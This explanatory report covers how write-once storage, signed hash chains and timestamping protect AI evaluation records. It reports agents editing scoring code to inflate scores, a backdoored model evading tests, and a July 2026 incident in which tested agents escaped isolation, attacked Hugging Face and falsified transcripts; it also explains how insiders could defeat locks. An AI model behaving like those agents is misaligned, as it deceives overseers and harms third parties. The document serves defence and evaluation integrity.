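# Write-once audit storage and attested sandbox workers for AI evaluation records

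## What is an evaluation record, and who can alter it?

Write-once audit storage and attested sandbox workers help protect the records of AI tests. People can read data in write-once storage but cannot change or delete it, either permanently or until a set date. An attestation is a signed statement of which software a machine has loaded, usually rooted in the machine's hardware. Both mechanisms serve people who must judge a test result without having run the test.

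An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do. The evaluator, which is the organisation that runs the test, may be the company that developed the system or a third party such as a government institute. The evaluation record is everything the evaluator keeps from the test: the task, the settings, a transcript of what the system did, the tools it called, the score, and the versions of the software involved. An outsider is anyone who has to judge that record without having run the test or controlled the machines, such as a regulator, an auditor or a reader of the published result. Outsiders mostly see just the score, and whether they should believe it depends on the record behind it and on who could have changed that record.

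### From task to published number

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how many of 100 programming tasks a coding agent can complete. (An agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands and edit files as well as write text.)

The evaluator begins with a protocol. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), advice to third-party evaluators from a network of nine countries and the European Union, defines this as the full set of procedures for choosing test items, wording prompts, querying the model and scoring its outputs. Evaluators often revise a protocol after seeing early results, for instance when a model refuses a task because of its wording. The network asks them to document each change, why they made it and what difference it made. Without that history, an outsider cannot tell whether the evaluator kept revising the protocol until it gave flattering results.

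For each task, the evaluator then starts a sandbox worker, which is an isolated machine, virtual machine or container where the agent works. The worker's exact starting contents, down to software versions, and the files the agent leaves behind are both worth saving.

While the agent works, a recorder writes down its messages, its commands and their results. Inspect, the evaluation tool from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), is a widely applicable example. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect writes a log for every task evaluated, with the name of the task and model, the time of creation, the generation settings, the amount of text processed and any error. For each attempt, it adds the input, the output, the target answer and the score. Even when logging works properly, Inspect by default keeps the raw request and response only for the first few calls to each model and any calls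 that failed, because storing them all takes space.

A transcript also misses much of what happens on the host, the machine that runs the worker. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for detecting whether an agent cheated, gives examples: which directories the worker could reach, how the scorer's inputs were assembled, and where the final score came from. It also tests whether a detector can tell runs that used a loophole from runs that merely had one available. Accuracy was 96% with host-side evidence and 36% with transcripts alone.

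A scorer, which is a program or sometimes another language model, then examines the output and returns a pass, a fail or a grade. The record should include the scorer's code, since one version may pass an output that another fails. Benchmarks often save enough to repeat the scoring. When Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) re-ran a benchmark's own scorer on saved outputs in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, some outputs recorded as passes scored zero, an error that can occur without tampering.

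Finally, the evaluator adds up the results and publishes a score, such as 41%. People can still change scores at this point, and sometimes they should. Inspect has a function for correcting a score if a grader turns out to have a bug. It keeps the old value next to the new one, with the editor's name and reason, and recomputes the totals. But the log is an ordinary file, stored as plain text in one of its two formats, and someone with write access could change a 0 to a 1 directly without leaving any such entry.

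### Who could alter it, and why

Of the parties that might alter an evaluation record, the tested AI is the least familiar. Developers train models to score well on tasks, and a model may learn to raise its score in a way nobody intended, which researchers call reward hacking. Much reward hacking leaves the record intact. If an agent copies an answer into its program, for example, the record shows it. The record is at risk when the agent can change the scoring code, the test files or the logs. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore asks for scoring functions that resist subversion by the models under test. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses AI tools to check transcripts for cheating, as CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* explains, so an agent that could change its transcript could remove the evidence. Zheng and colleagues found reward hacking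 in 69% of 456 runs that human reviewers had judged. They drew those runs from more than 31,000 and included some in which researchers had provoked the behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how often reward hacking happens in general.

The evaluator's staff can alter records without attacking the system, because they already have write access. An employee may correct an honest mistake, drop an embarrassing run as a "technical failure", or tidy up a faulty set-up before the client sees it. Someone outside the organisation may not be able to tell these changes apart.

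The model's developer has more at stake. A good score helps sell the product, and a low score may be convenient when the test measures a dangerous capability. A developer that runs its own tests has all the access its staff have. If a third party runs them, the developer usually still supplies the model, and the third party sees only what the model returns. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if someone alters the deployed system without changing its answers on the test, an evaluator who looks only at answers cannot detect the change, however many it collects. One alteration in the paper did not show up on the test suite but produced harmful outputs in 48–100% of cases once a trigger appeared. Each line in the record of such a test would be accurate, but the record would be wrong about which system it described.

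Another party is the host organisation, the cloud company or computing department whose machines run the test. Its administrators can ordinarily inspect a worker's memory and replace its disks. Their motive to tamper is weaker, unless the host also sells AI models, but an intruder who gains their privileges can do the same things. BenchShield treats the agent as the adversary and trusts the evaluation host, its operating system and the software that runs the containers. That is sensible for a benchmark designer guarding against cheating agents, but it gives no assurance to an outsider who doubts the evaluator.

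Accidents also alter records. UK AISI's release notes for Inspect list fixes for bugs that dropped sandbox events from the log, made a log-reading function skip some samples, and let agent commands bypass the recorder. Inspect also has a command, documented in UK AISI's *inspect log*, that rebuilds the log of a crashed run, with options to overwrite the damaged file and to omit the detailed list of events. The command helps researchers recover lost work, but the file it produces differs from the one the run wrote, and someone checking it later may struggle to distinguish a repair from a forgery.

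### Five properties

"Can the record be trusted?" is too coarse a question for choosing a mechanism. A checker may want any of five properties, and a record can have some without the others:

- **Unchanged content.** The saved data are the same, bit for bit, as when the recorder saved them.
- **Completeness.** Every run is there, and the whole of every run. An evaluator who runs a test five times and keeps the best result has changed nothing in the file that remains.
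- **Known origin.** The record came from the model, worker and software it names.
- **Order in time.** The checker can tell what happened before what, and in particular whether the evaluator fixed the protocol before seeing the results.
- **Availability.** The record still exists, and the checker can get at it.

Completeness is probably the hardest property for an outsider to establish, because a missing run leaves nothing to examine. The outsider needs independent evidence of which runs should exist, such as a run manifest (a list of planned runs that the evaluator commits to before starting).

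### Hashes, signatures and seals

Most of the mechanisms rely on the hash, a short fingerprint computed from data. Suppose five tasks have the results 1 0 1 1 0, where 1 is a pass. A toy hash might start with the number 7 and, for each result in turn, multiply by 31, add the result and keep the last two digits. The steps give 18, 58, 99, 70 and 70, so the record's hash is 70. If someone changes the second result to a pass, the steps give 18, 59, 30, 31 and 61, so the hash becomes 61. A checker who wrote down 70 beforehand can tell that the record has changed.

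A forger could soon get around the toy hash because it has only 100 possible outputs. For example, the record 1 1 0 0 1 also gives 70. SHA-256, a commonly used hash function, has 2^256 possible outputs, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two inputs with the same output. Its output is 32 bytes whether the input is five digits or several gigabytes of transcripts.

A hash stored next to the record protects it against accidental changes but offers little protection against deliberate ones, since whoever edits the record can compute a new hash and replace the old one. The checker needs to know who vouches for the hash. A digital signature ties the record to a secret key. Only the holder of that key can compute the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If the evaluator signs the hash 70, a stranger cannot make a valid signature for 61, but the evaluator can, and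 so could sign a second, more favorable version of the record. A signature also provides no information about runs that nobody signed.

Hashes and signatures make a record tamper-evident, meaning that people can still change it, but a checker can detect the change afterwards. Tamper-resistant storage prevents the change. The difference matters most when somebody destroys a record outright, because detecting the loss doesn't bring the record back.

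### An experiment with editable scoring code

The worry about the tested AI has experimental support. Atinafu and Cohen (2026), in *RewardHackingAgents*, gave agents a workspace containing data, a training script and an evaluation script, and let them propose edits to raise a test score. The three machine-learning tasks were predicting credit risk, classifying images, and judging whether a sentence is positive or negative. The agents used two small language models, TinyLlama with 1.1 billion parameters and a version of Qwen with 7 billion.

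An agent could corrupt the result by editing the evaluation script, or by letting the training script read test data that should have stayed hidden. The researchers compared four protection regimes, first with scripted attacks that tried both routes in 120 episodes per regime and model:

| Regime | Editing the evaluation script | Reading hidden test data |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | always succeeds | always succeeds |
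| Scoring with a clean copy of the code, outside the workspace | never succeeds | always succeeds |
| No access to test data during training | always succeeds | never succeeds |
| Both protections | never succeeds | never succeeds |

"Natural" agents, whose prompt asked for a better score and did not mention tampering, then ran for 240 episodes per regime and model. They tried to tamper with the evaluation in half of the episodes. Half of the episodes ended with a compromised score when the evaluation script was editable, and none did when scoring happened outside the workspace.

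That zero follows from the design. Under outside scoring, the system replaces whatever number the agent's script reports with the trusted one, so the agent's edits cannot change the score. The experiment confirms that the protection works as built against this kind of agent. It is not evidence that the agents stopped trying to change their scores. Outside scoring increased the median running time by about 25–31%, compared with about 2% in control runs where the agent made no edits.

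The figure of one half should be interpreted cautiously because it pools equal numbers of two types of natural agent, and Atinafu and Cohen give no separate rates. If one type edited the evaluation script every time and the other never did, the pooled rate would be exactly 0.5 for both models, which matches the reported result. Nothing in the paper confirms this reading, and because the rate is reported to one decimal place, ordinary variation around a half could produce the same number. But if the reading is right, the 50% reflects how many episodes the researchers assigned to each type, and the main finding is that one way of setting up an agent reliably leads to edits of the scoring code. The definition of an attempt is also broad because it includes any patch to the evaluation script, even a clumsy rewrite that does not inflate the score.

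The study gives no usable estimate of how often agents tamper, but it shows that agents will change scoring code they can edit, even without instructions to cheat, and that moving the code out of their reach protects the score. This behavior is not limited to small models. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which agents could edit the test files or write the expected answers into their programs, recorded explicit reward hacking by OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

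The experiment's logs showed no attempt by the natural agents to read hidden data, but the logging ran inside the episode's own process and could miss reads by other programs that the process started. In the unprotected control runs, where the agent changed nothing, the reported and trusted scores still disagreed in 7 of 120 episodes with TinyLlama and 4 of 120 with Qwen. The researchers labelled these cases inconclusive, which seems right, because a mismatch alone does not prove tampering.

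### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, got around the isolation between them and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's premises. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), many agents took an interest in their own transcripts because they wrongly believed an automated scorer would read them. Some agents made their transcripts show actions and results that differed from what had happened.

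The investigators found clear evidence of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most of the transcripts came from a search for those that had used an unsanctioned message board, so the 7% can't be applied to OpenAI's evaluations as a whole. All the falsifications the investigators saw were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out. They expected the true share to be somewhat higher because their automated search had missed several known cases.

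Agents could edit logs inside their own containers, but OpenAI's transcripts did not come from those logs, so such edits did not change them. The investigators saw no successful edit of the source transcripts for 7 to 13 July. Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the work, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, repeats this finding. The source transcripts still contained false entries, but these were already false when the recorder received them, so better protection of the stored files would not have prevented them.

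The investigation depended heavily on OpenAI, the company under investigation. OpenAI chose the period in scope, 26 June to 13 July, although it has said that agents continued to compromise its infrastructure afterwards. The parties agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information from the report, though METR could state whether anything important was missing. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The transcripts were too long for people to read, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, although that model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to deter companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction.

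OpenAI was forthcoming by the standards of such arrangements. A planned visit of two days grew into six days over three visits, and the set of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300 after the investigators pointed out gaps. Still, on each of the five properties they had to work with less than proof:

| Property | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Unchanged content | Falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts. For the message board, a copy that OpenAI made on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it; METR thought material alteration unlikely |
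| Completeness | Small gaps in most transcripts, partly because containers had reset; a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, by METR's estimate |
| Known origin | OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted, and no sign to the contrary; no chance to query the main model involved |
| Order in time | No times for individual actions; METR reconstructed them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved |
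| Availability | Six days on the premises; some details that METR could not go back and check after leaving |

METR was able to run its own test of whether the transcripts were complete. It drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From the matches, it concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. The test was possible because there were two separate records of the same events, although both came from OpenAI.

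## What does write-once storage guarantee?

In the July 2026 incident, METR had to judge how likely it was that agents with administrator rights had altered their message board. Write-once storage, also called WORM ("write once, read many"), is a way to avoid having to make that judgement. It is meant to stop intruders and employees from changing stored records, whatever rights they have acquired. How well it does so depends on whether changes are blocked by the physics of the medium, the firmware inside a drive, or software on a cloud company's servers.

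### Discs, drives and cloud stores

A write-once optical disc stores data as permanent marks that no one, including an administrator, can undo with a password or command. But someone with physical access to the disc can burn a second one with altered contents and swap it for the original. *Towards Regulatory Compliance in Data Management*, a conference tutorial (Sion and Winslett, 2007), lists such "replication attacks" among the weaknesses of optical discs, along with cost, bulk and slow access.

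Optical discs fell out of common use mainly because they could not handle the volume of records. Hsu, Huang and Ong (2004) observed in an IBM white paper, *Content Immutable Storage*, that the discs were no longer improving much in speed and density while the volume of records kept growing, which left organisations with huge collections they could not search quickly. The format has since become a niche product. Sony released a 5-terabyte generation in 2020 and discontinued it in 2024, according to Guardiola Múzquiz, González-Gómez and Soriano-Salvador (2026) in *The Reverse File System*.

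Magnetic tape and disks are rewriteable, so a write-once version needs something that rejects the command to overwrite. In tape systems this is usually the drive. Quantum's product, for example, puts an unalterable electronic key on each cartridge, but Sion and Winslett point out that the assurance depends on people using a compliant drive. Disk systems rely on more elaborate software, which Hsu and colleagues thought gave inadequate protection against insiders. For example, Sion and Winslett quote IBM's claim that its archive manager made early deletion extremely difficult, short of physical destruction, deliberate corruption of the data or deletion of the manager's own database, any of which an administrator could do.

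A cheaper design moves enforcement out of the computer that produces the log. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer, to build a device for about €100 that plugs into a server and looks like an ordinary USB disk. The device uses the raw blocks it receives to work out which file the server is trying to change. For a protected log file, it keeps additions at the end and discards every other change, so an intruder who takes over the server cannot rewrite the log. If someone gets past the device's protections, a separate verification tool can detect changes to entries already saved. This design would suit a recorder that must survive a break-in by the agent it is recording, but it does not stop someone with physical access from disposing of the device.

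In a cloud store, the provider's software rejects changes to write-once records, and the customer never handles the disks. A widely used example is S3 Object Lock from Amazon Web Services (AWS), whose documentation describes its guarantees.

### How a cloud lock works

S3 stores files in containers called buckets. Object Lock works only in buckets with versioning switched on, where uploading a file under an existing name creates a new version and keeps the old one. Each version has its own identifier. According to AWS's *Locking objects with Object Lock*, a lock protects one version of a file, so new versions can still be uploaded under the same name.

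A customer can lock a version with a retention period, a legal hold, or both. A retention period blocks ordinary deletion until its retain-until date. If the customer does not yet know the right date, an "event hold" keeps the version locked until someone releases it, and for a fixed period afterwards. A legal hold has no end date and lasts until someone removes it. Any user with the relevant permission can do this, so a legal hold is less strict than it sounds.

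Retention periods come in two modes. In governance mode, users with a special permission can shorten the period or delete the file. The request must include an explicit override, but the AWS web console adds it by default, so a privileged employee who clicks "delete" will succeed. In compliance mode, users can lengthen the period, but no user in the account can shorten it or delete the version, not even the root user, who otherwise has full control.

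An outsider can't tell from the words "object lock" alone which mode is in force. VAST Data, which sells storage that accepts the same locking commands, supports governance mode only. SnapLock, a locking system for disk storage, similarly has a strict mode for external rules and a looser one for a company's internal policies, according to Lenovo's *Archive and Compliance Power Guide*.

An evaluator can give a bucket a default retention period, so that every file is locked on upload. However, settings on an individual upload override the default. If a recorder uploads a file with an explicit one-day lock, the file is locked for only one day, unless the evaluator has also set a minimum period in the bucket's access policy.

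### A "corrected" score

Suppose the agent from the earlier example passes 41 of 100 tasks. On 1 March 2027 the recorder uploads the result as scores.json, locked in compliance mode for five years. Call this version A. In June an employee uploads a "corrected" file under the same name, with a score of 47, and AWS accepts it as version B. In September someone deletes scores.json without specifying a version. AWS reports success, but it has only placed a delete marker on top of the two versions. The employee then tries to delete version A by its identifier, and AWS denies the request.

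| After this step | A reader who asks for scores.json gets | A reader who asks for version A gets |
|---|---|---|
| March: original upload | 41 | 41 |
| June: "corrected" upload | 47 | 41 |
| September: deletion by name | no file | 41 |
| September: failed deletion of version A | no file | 41 |
| March 2032: lock expires, employee deletes version A | no file | no file |

The lock always worked as AWS describes, but from June onwards it did not help a reader who knew only the file's name. The correction may have been honest. A careful evaluator would want both versions locked so that readers could see the mistake and the correction.

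To find the original version of a file, a reader needs its version identifier or permission to list all the versions in the bucket. The reader also needs the original's hash to recognise it. The reader can use the hash to check a copy that arrives by email or from another provider, where the identifier is useless, but cannot use it to retrieve the file. An evaluator should therefore publish both the identifier and the hash when it saves the file. If it waits, it can publish those of a later version instead, and the reader will have no reason to suspect that the original exists. A public log can hold the hash where the evaluator cannot later replace it.

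### Rules from the securities trade

Much of the market for write-once storage grew out of financial regulation. Broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or on their own account, must keep business records for set periods, often three years. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses those records to look for fraud. When the SEC (1997) first let firms keep these records electronically, its Rule 17a-4(f) required a "non-rewriteable, non-erasable" format, and the drafters mostly had optical discs in mind.

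Vendors of magnetic disk systems then asked whether their products qualified. The SEC's *Electronic Storage of Broker-Dealer Records* (2003) accepted rewriteable disks if built-in hardware and software codes prevented any change until the retention period ended. Nobody could switch those codes off in the systems it considered. It rejected systems that relied on passwords or approval policies, as well as those that only kept a fingerprint of each record, so tamper-evident storage was not enough.

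The SEC (2022) later relaxed the rule. Since 2023, firms may use either write-once storage or a system with an audit trail that can recreate the original of any record someone modifies or deletes. Firms had complained that they were running write-once systems only to satisfy the rule. Their working systems changed with every trade, while the write-once copies were snapshots that were hard to search. SEC staff, too, usually asked for records from the working systems, and turned to the write-once copy when they suspected alteration.

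That division of labour would suit AI evaluations. Researchers can search and annotate transcripts in an ordinary database and keep a locked copy for disputes.

The audit-trail option is harder to apply to AI evaluations. The SEC regards it as giving the same level of protection as write-once storage, and it rejected a looser standard of "appropriate systems and controls", which trade associations had requested, because that standard set no specific, testable outcome. But the SEC can demand a record along with its audit trail, and each firm must have a third party or one of its own executives, with access to the system, sign a written undertaking to supply them. A reader of a published AI evaluation can't demand either, and so depends on whoever guards the trail.

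*SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022), a briefing by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the audit trail need only cover final records, not drafts that firms aren't otherwise required to keep. Under a similar rule, an evaluator could label a disappointing run a draft and leave it out of the audit trail.

### What a product assessment establishes

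Storage companies often advertise that a consultancy has assessed their product against these rules. AWS, for instance, cites an assessment of Object Lock by Cohasset Associates, which specialises in records management. Cohasset's *Compliance Assessment Report* (2024), on a Broadcom storage product, describes the firm's criteria as the SEC's technical requirements, read together with its interpretations of 2001, 2003 and 2019.

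An assessment like this is useful evidence that a product can meet the rule's requirements when a customer sets it up properly. But it comes from a private firm, and the SEC has not approved the product. The SEC used to require a broker-dealer to provide a statement from itself, the vendor or another expert that its storage met the conditions, but dropped this requirement in its 2022 amendment. The assessment also doesn't show how a particular customer uses the product. An AI evaluator could truthfully say that it stores its records on an assessed product and still have the lock turned off or set to governance mode.

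Storage can also meet the rule without being able to resist a determined insider. Sion (2008), in *Strong WORM*, called existing compliance storage products "fundamentally vulnerable" to malicious behaviour because their makers had designed them for a weaker opponent than the products faced.

### Who can still defeat the lock

A compliance-mode lock in the cloud prevents ordinary users and administrators from destroying the locked version of a record, although anyone who can upload files can hide it under a new version. An administrator can also set shorter retention periods for future records, or wait for the lock to expire, which is how locks usually end. The evaluator chooses the expiry date. A sensible precaution, suggested by the SEC's 2003 guidance, is to have the system keep a record permanently if nobody has given it a retention period.

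The account owner can still delete a compliance-locked file early by deleting the account that holds it, which AWS states is the only way to do so. Hsu and colleagues were fairly unconcerned about wholesale destruction of this sort, since it would be obvious and might create a presumption of guilt. Their argument is weaker for AI evaluations because it assumes that someone knows the records existed and can impose consequences. An evaluator could keep a single sensitive evaluation in a separate account, and few people would notice if that account were closed. Keeping a second copy in an account that someone else controls is a better safeguard than relying on the owner's fear of looking guilty.

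Destroying an encryption key can have much the same effect as destroying the file. If the evaluator encrypts a record before uploading it and later erases the only key, the storage lock still preserves the file, but nobody can read it. Some organisations do this deliberately to meet a duty to erase personal data. An outsider who needs the record to stay readable therefore needs to know who else holds the key.

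The lock constrains the storage provider less, because the provider runs the software that enforces it. AWS's promise covers users in the customer's account, but the customer has no technical means of stopping AWS's own engineers from bypassing the lock. Carbunar and Sion argue that existing compliance systems do not work once a company hands its data to a cloud provider. That seems too harsh for the typical AI evaluation, where the provider has little reason to help an evaluator cheat and there is a benefit to keeping the disks out of the evaluator's control. That benefit disappears when the evaluator is itself a cloud company, as some large AI developers are.

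Write-once storage cannot stop a thief from taking the disks, but copies at another site protect against losing the record. Someone who swaps the disks is more dangerous. Sion (2010), in *Method And Apparatus For Tamper-proof Wirte-once-read-many Computer Storage*, a patent application, describes how an insider could copy an altered version of the data onto an identical disk, compute matching checksums and swap it for the original. Disks fail often, so replacing them is part of an administrator's normal work and attracts no attention.

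Clocks are another weak point, since a lock opens when the system's clock reaches the expiry date. On a machine in the evaluator's own building, an administrator who can move the clock forward five years may be able to open a five-year lock the same day. Cloud customers cannot reset the provider's clock, but they have to trust it.

### Moving to a new store

If records must be kept for longer than the storage equipment lasts, the evaluator has to copy them to a new store, and it can change them while copying them. The new store will then lock the altered records just as it would have locked the originals.

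Sion's design, Strong WORM, addresses both this problem and the swapped disk. It adds a tamper-resistant processor to the storage server, a small computer that destroys its secrets if someone breaks into its casing. The ordinary processor stores the data and answers readers, but only the tamper-resistant processor can sign. Whenever someone saves a record, the tamper-resistant processor gives it the next serial number and makes two signatures, one covering the number and the retention settings, and the other the number and a hash of the data.

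Suppose the store has issued numbers 1 to 6, and records 1 and 2 have expired. The protected processor signs a lower boundary of 3, the oldest live record, and an upper boundary of 6, the newest. A reader who asks for record 5 must receive data that match the record's signed hash. To prove that record 2 has expired, the store presents the signed lower boundary. To prove that there is no record 7, it presents the signed upper boundary, which includes a timestamp so that readers can reject one more than a few minutes old. If record 4 expires before record 3, the protected processor signs a separate proof of deletion for it. If an insider removes record 5, the store has none of these proofs for it, so a reader who asks for that record can tell that something is wrong.

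The protected processor also keeps its own clock inside the casing. A legal hold needs a regulator's signature, and only the authority that set the hold can release it. With Object Lock, however, the evaluator's own staff may be able to release a hold.

A move to a new store takes four steps:

1. The operator obtains a certificate from the regulator that names the old and new protected processors and carries a time stamp.
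2. The old processor checks the regulator's signature.
3. The two processors confirm each other's identity and agree on an encryption key.
4. The old processor sends its protected state to the new one over the encrypted channel, and the ordinary machines copy the bulk of the data.

Since the signed hashes cover the data, an altered copy would no longer match them.

This protection slows the system. Heat limits what designers can put inside a sealed casing, and the processor that Sion used ran at 266 MHz, compared with 3,400 MHz for the ordinary one next to it. Sion reported over 2,500 transactions per second. Sion and Winslett's tutorial reports 3,600 to 3,700 updates per second in bursts of four to six hours, but only 450 to 500 as a sustained rate. To reach the burst rate, the design uses weaker signatures at first and replaces them later, and it temporarily trusts the ordinary processor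 to compute the hashes. The guarantee is weaker during that interval. An evaluator that saves one file per run would rarely need the burst rate, so it could probably avoid weakening the guarantee.

Sion and Winslett claim that write-once storage is impossible without active tamper-proof hardware. This is persuasive if the owner of the records also has the machines that store them. The argument is weaker for a cloud service, where the provider has the machines, but the customer must then trust the provider, whereas a Strong WORM customer would trust the maker of the sealed processor. Strong WORM also needs a regulator to sign certificates, and AI evaluators would have to find someone to do this. A simpler partial remedy is to publish the hashes of all records before moving them, so that readers can check the copies in the new store against the hashes.

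### Before the lock closes

Even perfect write-once storage protects a record only after the record reaches it. Sion and Winslett write, "We do not prevent history. Just history rewriting." They admit that it is a little artificial to trust the owner to save records honestly and then distrust the same owner afterwards. They note that a dishonest owner would just not log the suspicious emails.

The assumption is reasonable for a broker, who may save an email in January and find out in June that it is incriminating. It is much less safe for an AI evaluator, who sees the score as soon as the test finishes and may want to change it before the file is saved. Guardiola Múzquiz and colleagues point out that Object Lock does not let a recorder add lines to a stored file. A recorder that uploads one transcript at the end of a two-hour run therefore leaves it unprotected for two hours. Uploading a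 separate file every minute would cut this to about a minute, but it would not help with entries that were false from the start.

An outsider may also be unable to tell whether the lock was on. AWS shows a file's lock mode, retain-until date and legal holds only to users with the right permissions, and the evaluator decides who has them. If the evaluator doesn't grant them, the outsider must trust its claim that there was a lock. An outsider who has permission can read the current settings directly from AWS, but cannot tell from them whether someone deleted an earlier version before the lock came on or whether some runs never reached the bucket.

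## How can an outsider detect that a log was changed?

An outsider often has to trust the evaluator's claim that a storage lock was on. Cryptographic logs reduce the need for that trust, because anyone who holds a short hash of a record, or of a list of millions of records, can check whether the data has changed since the hash was computed. The simplest design is easy to defeat, and the more complex ones came from attempts to fix it.

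### A hash chain

Suppose the evaluator runs its 100 programming tasks in four batches of 25, and the agent passes 12, 9, 11 and 9 of them, or 41 in all. The evaluator can store the results as a hash chain, a list in which each entry includes the hash of the one before. If r_i is record number i and H is the hash function, the link for that record is

h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)

where || joins two pieces of data end to end.

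The earlier toy hash (multiply by 31, add the new number, keep the last two digits) shows the effect, again starting from 7. Suppose someone changes the second batch from 9 passes to 15, which raises the total to 47:

| Batch | Original passes | Link | Altered passes | Link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 29 | 12 | 29 |
| 2 | 9 | 08 | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | 11 | 59 | 11 | 45 |
| 4 | 9 | 38 | 9 | 04 |

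If the forger doesn't change the stored links, a checker who recomputes them gets 14 for the second batch, but the file has 08. If the forger corrects that link too, the mismatch moves to the third batch. To remove the mismatch, the forger has to recompute every later link, which changes the last one from 38 to 04.

Someone who can rewrite the whole file can easily do this and produce a valid chain. Only a checker who already has the number 38, from somewhere the forger cannot reach, will notice the change. The chain therefore reduces what must be stored safely from the whole log to one short number.

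Checking the chain also doesn't detect records deleted from its end. If someone deletes the fourth record, the links 29, 08 and 59 still form a valid chain, and the test appears to have stopped after three batches. An evaluator whose last batch went badly could delete its record without computing anything.

### Signing the links

If the evaluator signs each link, a forger without the secret key can no longer recompute the chain. But the forger can still cut off the end of the log, because the remaining links keep their valid signatures. The evaluator, or anyone who steals its key, can also sign a second version of the log.

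The timing of the evaluator's signature also matters. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditable Agents*, a paper on what AI agents' records should contain, that a signature added later cannot show that nobody altered the record beforehand. If an evaluator keeps transcripts in an editable folder all week and signs them on Friday, an outsider can use the signature to detect only changes made after the signing.

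### Keys that the recorder erases

Key theft is a particular worry when the recorder runs on the same machine as the tested agent. An agent that breaks into the recorder and finds the signing key could rewrite the log from its first entry. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* describes a way to limit the damage by replacing the key after every entry.

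Their design has an untrusted machine, which writes the log, and a trusted machine somewhere else. The two machines share a secret starting key. For each entry, the logging machine does the following:

1. It encrypts the entry and computes the next link of the hash chain.
2. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for that link. The code does the job of a signature, except that the same secret key both makes it and checks it.
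3. It hashes the current key to produce the next one, then erases the current key.

Nobody can feasibly run a hash function backwards. So if an agent takes over the machine just after entry 300, it finds the key for entry 301 and can compute all later keys, but it cannot recover the key for entry 300 or any earlier one. It also cannot read the earlier entries, because their encryption keys were derived from keys that have been erased. It can delete those entries but cannot write valid replacements, so the trusted machine will find a gap when it next receives the log. The trusted machine still has the starting key, so it can compute every later key. It only has to check the code on the last link, because that link depends on all the entries before it.

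Schneier and Kelsey also address the deletion of entries from the end of a log. When the log is complete, the logging machine writes a closing entry and erases the final key, so nobody can later shorten the log and close it again at an earlier point. It also registers each new log with the trusted machine at the start, so an intruder cannot make the whole log disappear unnoticed. If an intruder deletes the latest entries during a run, the closing entry will be missing, but a crash would leave the same trace.

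No such scheme protects entries written after the break-in, because the intruder then controls what the machine logs. In a later message that Travis H. (2006) quotes in *Interesting bit of a quote*, Kelsey warned more broadly that these logs work only if the logging machine records entries truthfully when it writes them. Erasing keys would not have prevented the false transcript entries of July 2026.

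Schneier and Kelsey considered their method worthwhile only where the logging machine lacks a fast and reliable connection to a trusted machine. With such a connection, the logging machine can send each entry to the trusted machine as it occurs. A sandbox worker in a data centre usually has such a connection, so most evaluators should probably send events straight to a separate recorder and use erased keys to protect events not yet sent.

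The scheme offers much less protection against the evaluator itself. The evaluator would normally set up both machines, so it would know the starting key and could recompute everything from it. An outsider would need the key to check the codes, and could then forge them too. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter object to logging schemes of this type because they therefore rule out public auditing. In his 2006 message, Kelsey credits Jason Holt with a version that uses digital signatures, which anyone can check. Yavuz and colleagues describe signature-based schemes as burdensome for both the logger and the checker. Even with signatures, an outsider cannot watch a machine erase a key, and an evaluator that secretly kept the old keys could still forge old entries.

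### Dates in a newspaper

The evaluator cannot rewrite a hash that other people already hold. This idea goes back to Haber and Stornetta's *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), which proposed two schemes for dating easily edited files by time-stamping "the data, not the medium". Bayer, Haber and Stornetta's *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (1992) summarised both schemes.

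In the linking scheme, customers send hashes of their documents to a timestamping service, which joins them into a single chain. The service never sees the documents. It could backdate one only by inserting a hash in the middle of the chain, which would change every later link, including links that other customers hold. In the random-witness scheme, other customers date and sign the hash. The hash determines which customers sign, so the person submitting the document cannot choose them.

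Bayer and colleagues also suggested printing a daily summary hash in a newspaper. Libraries in many places keep copies, so altering the published value would be very difficult. Surety has used the linking scheme since 1995, according to the Decentralized Thoughts blog post *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), which includes photographs of Haber holding *The New York Times* with the hash circled. In *Our Technology*, Surety describes publishing a new hash in the *Times* every week and claims that nobody, including Surety, can backdate a record. For a reader who relies on the newspaper alone, that claim seems right only to within about a week, because Surety could rebuild the latest part of the chain before the next hash is printed. Only customers who already hold links from that part could object.

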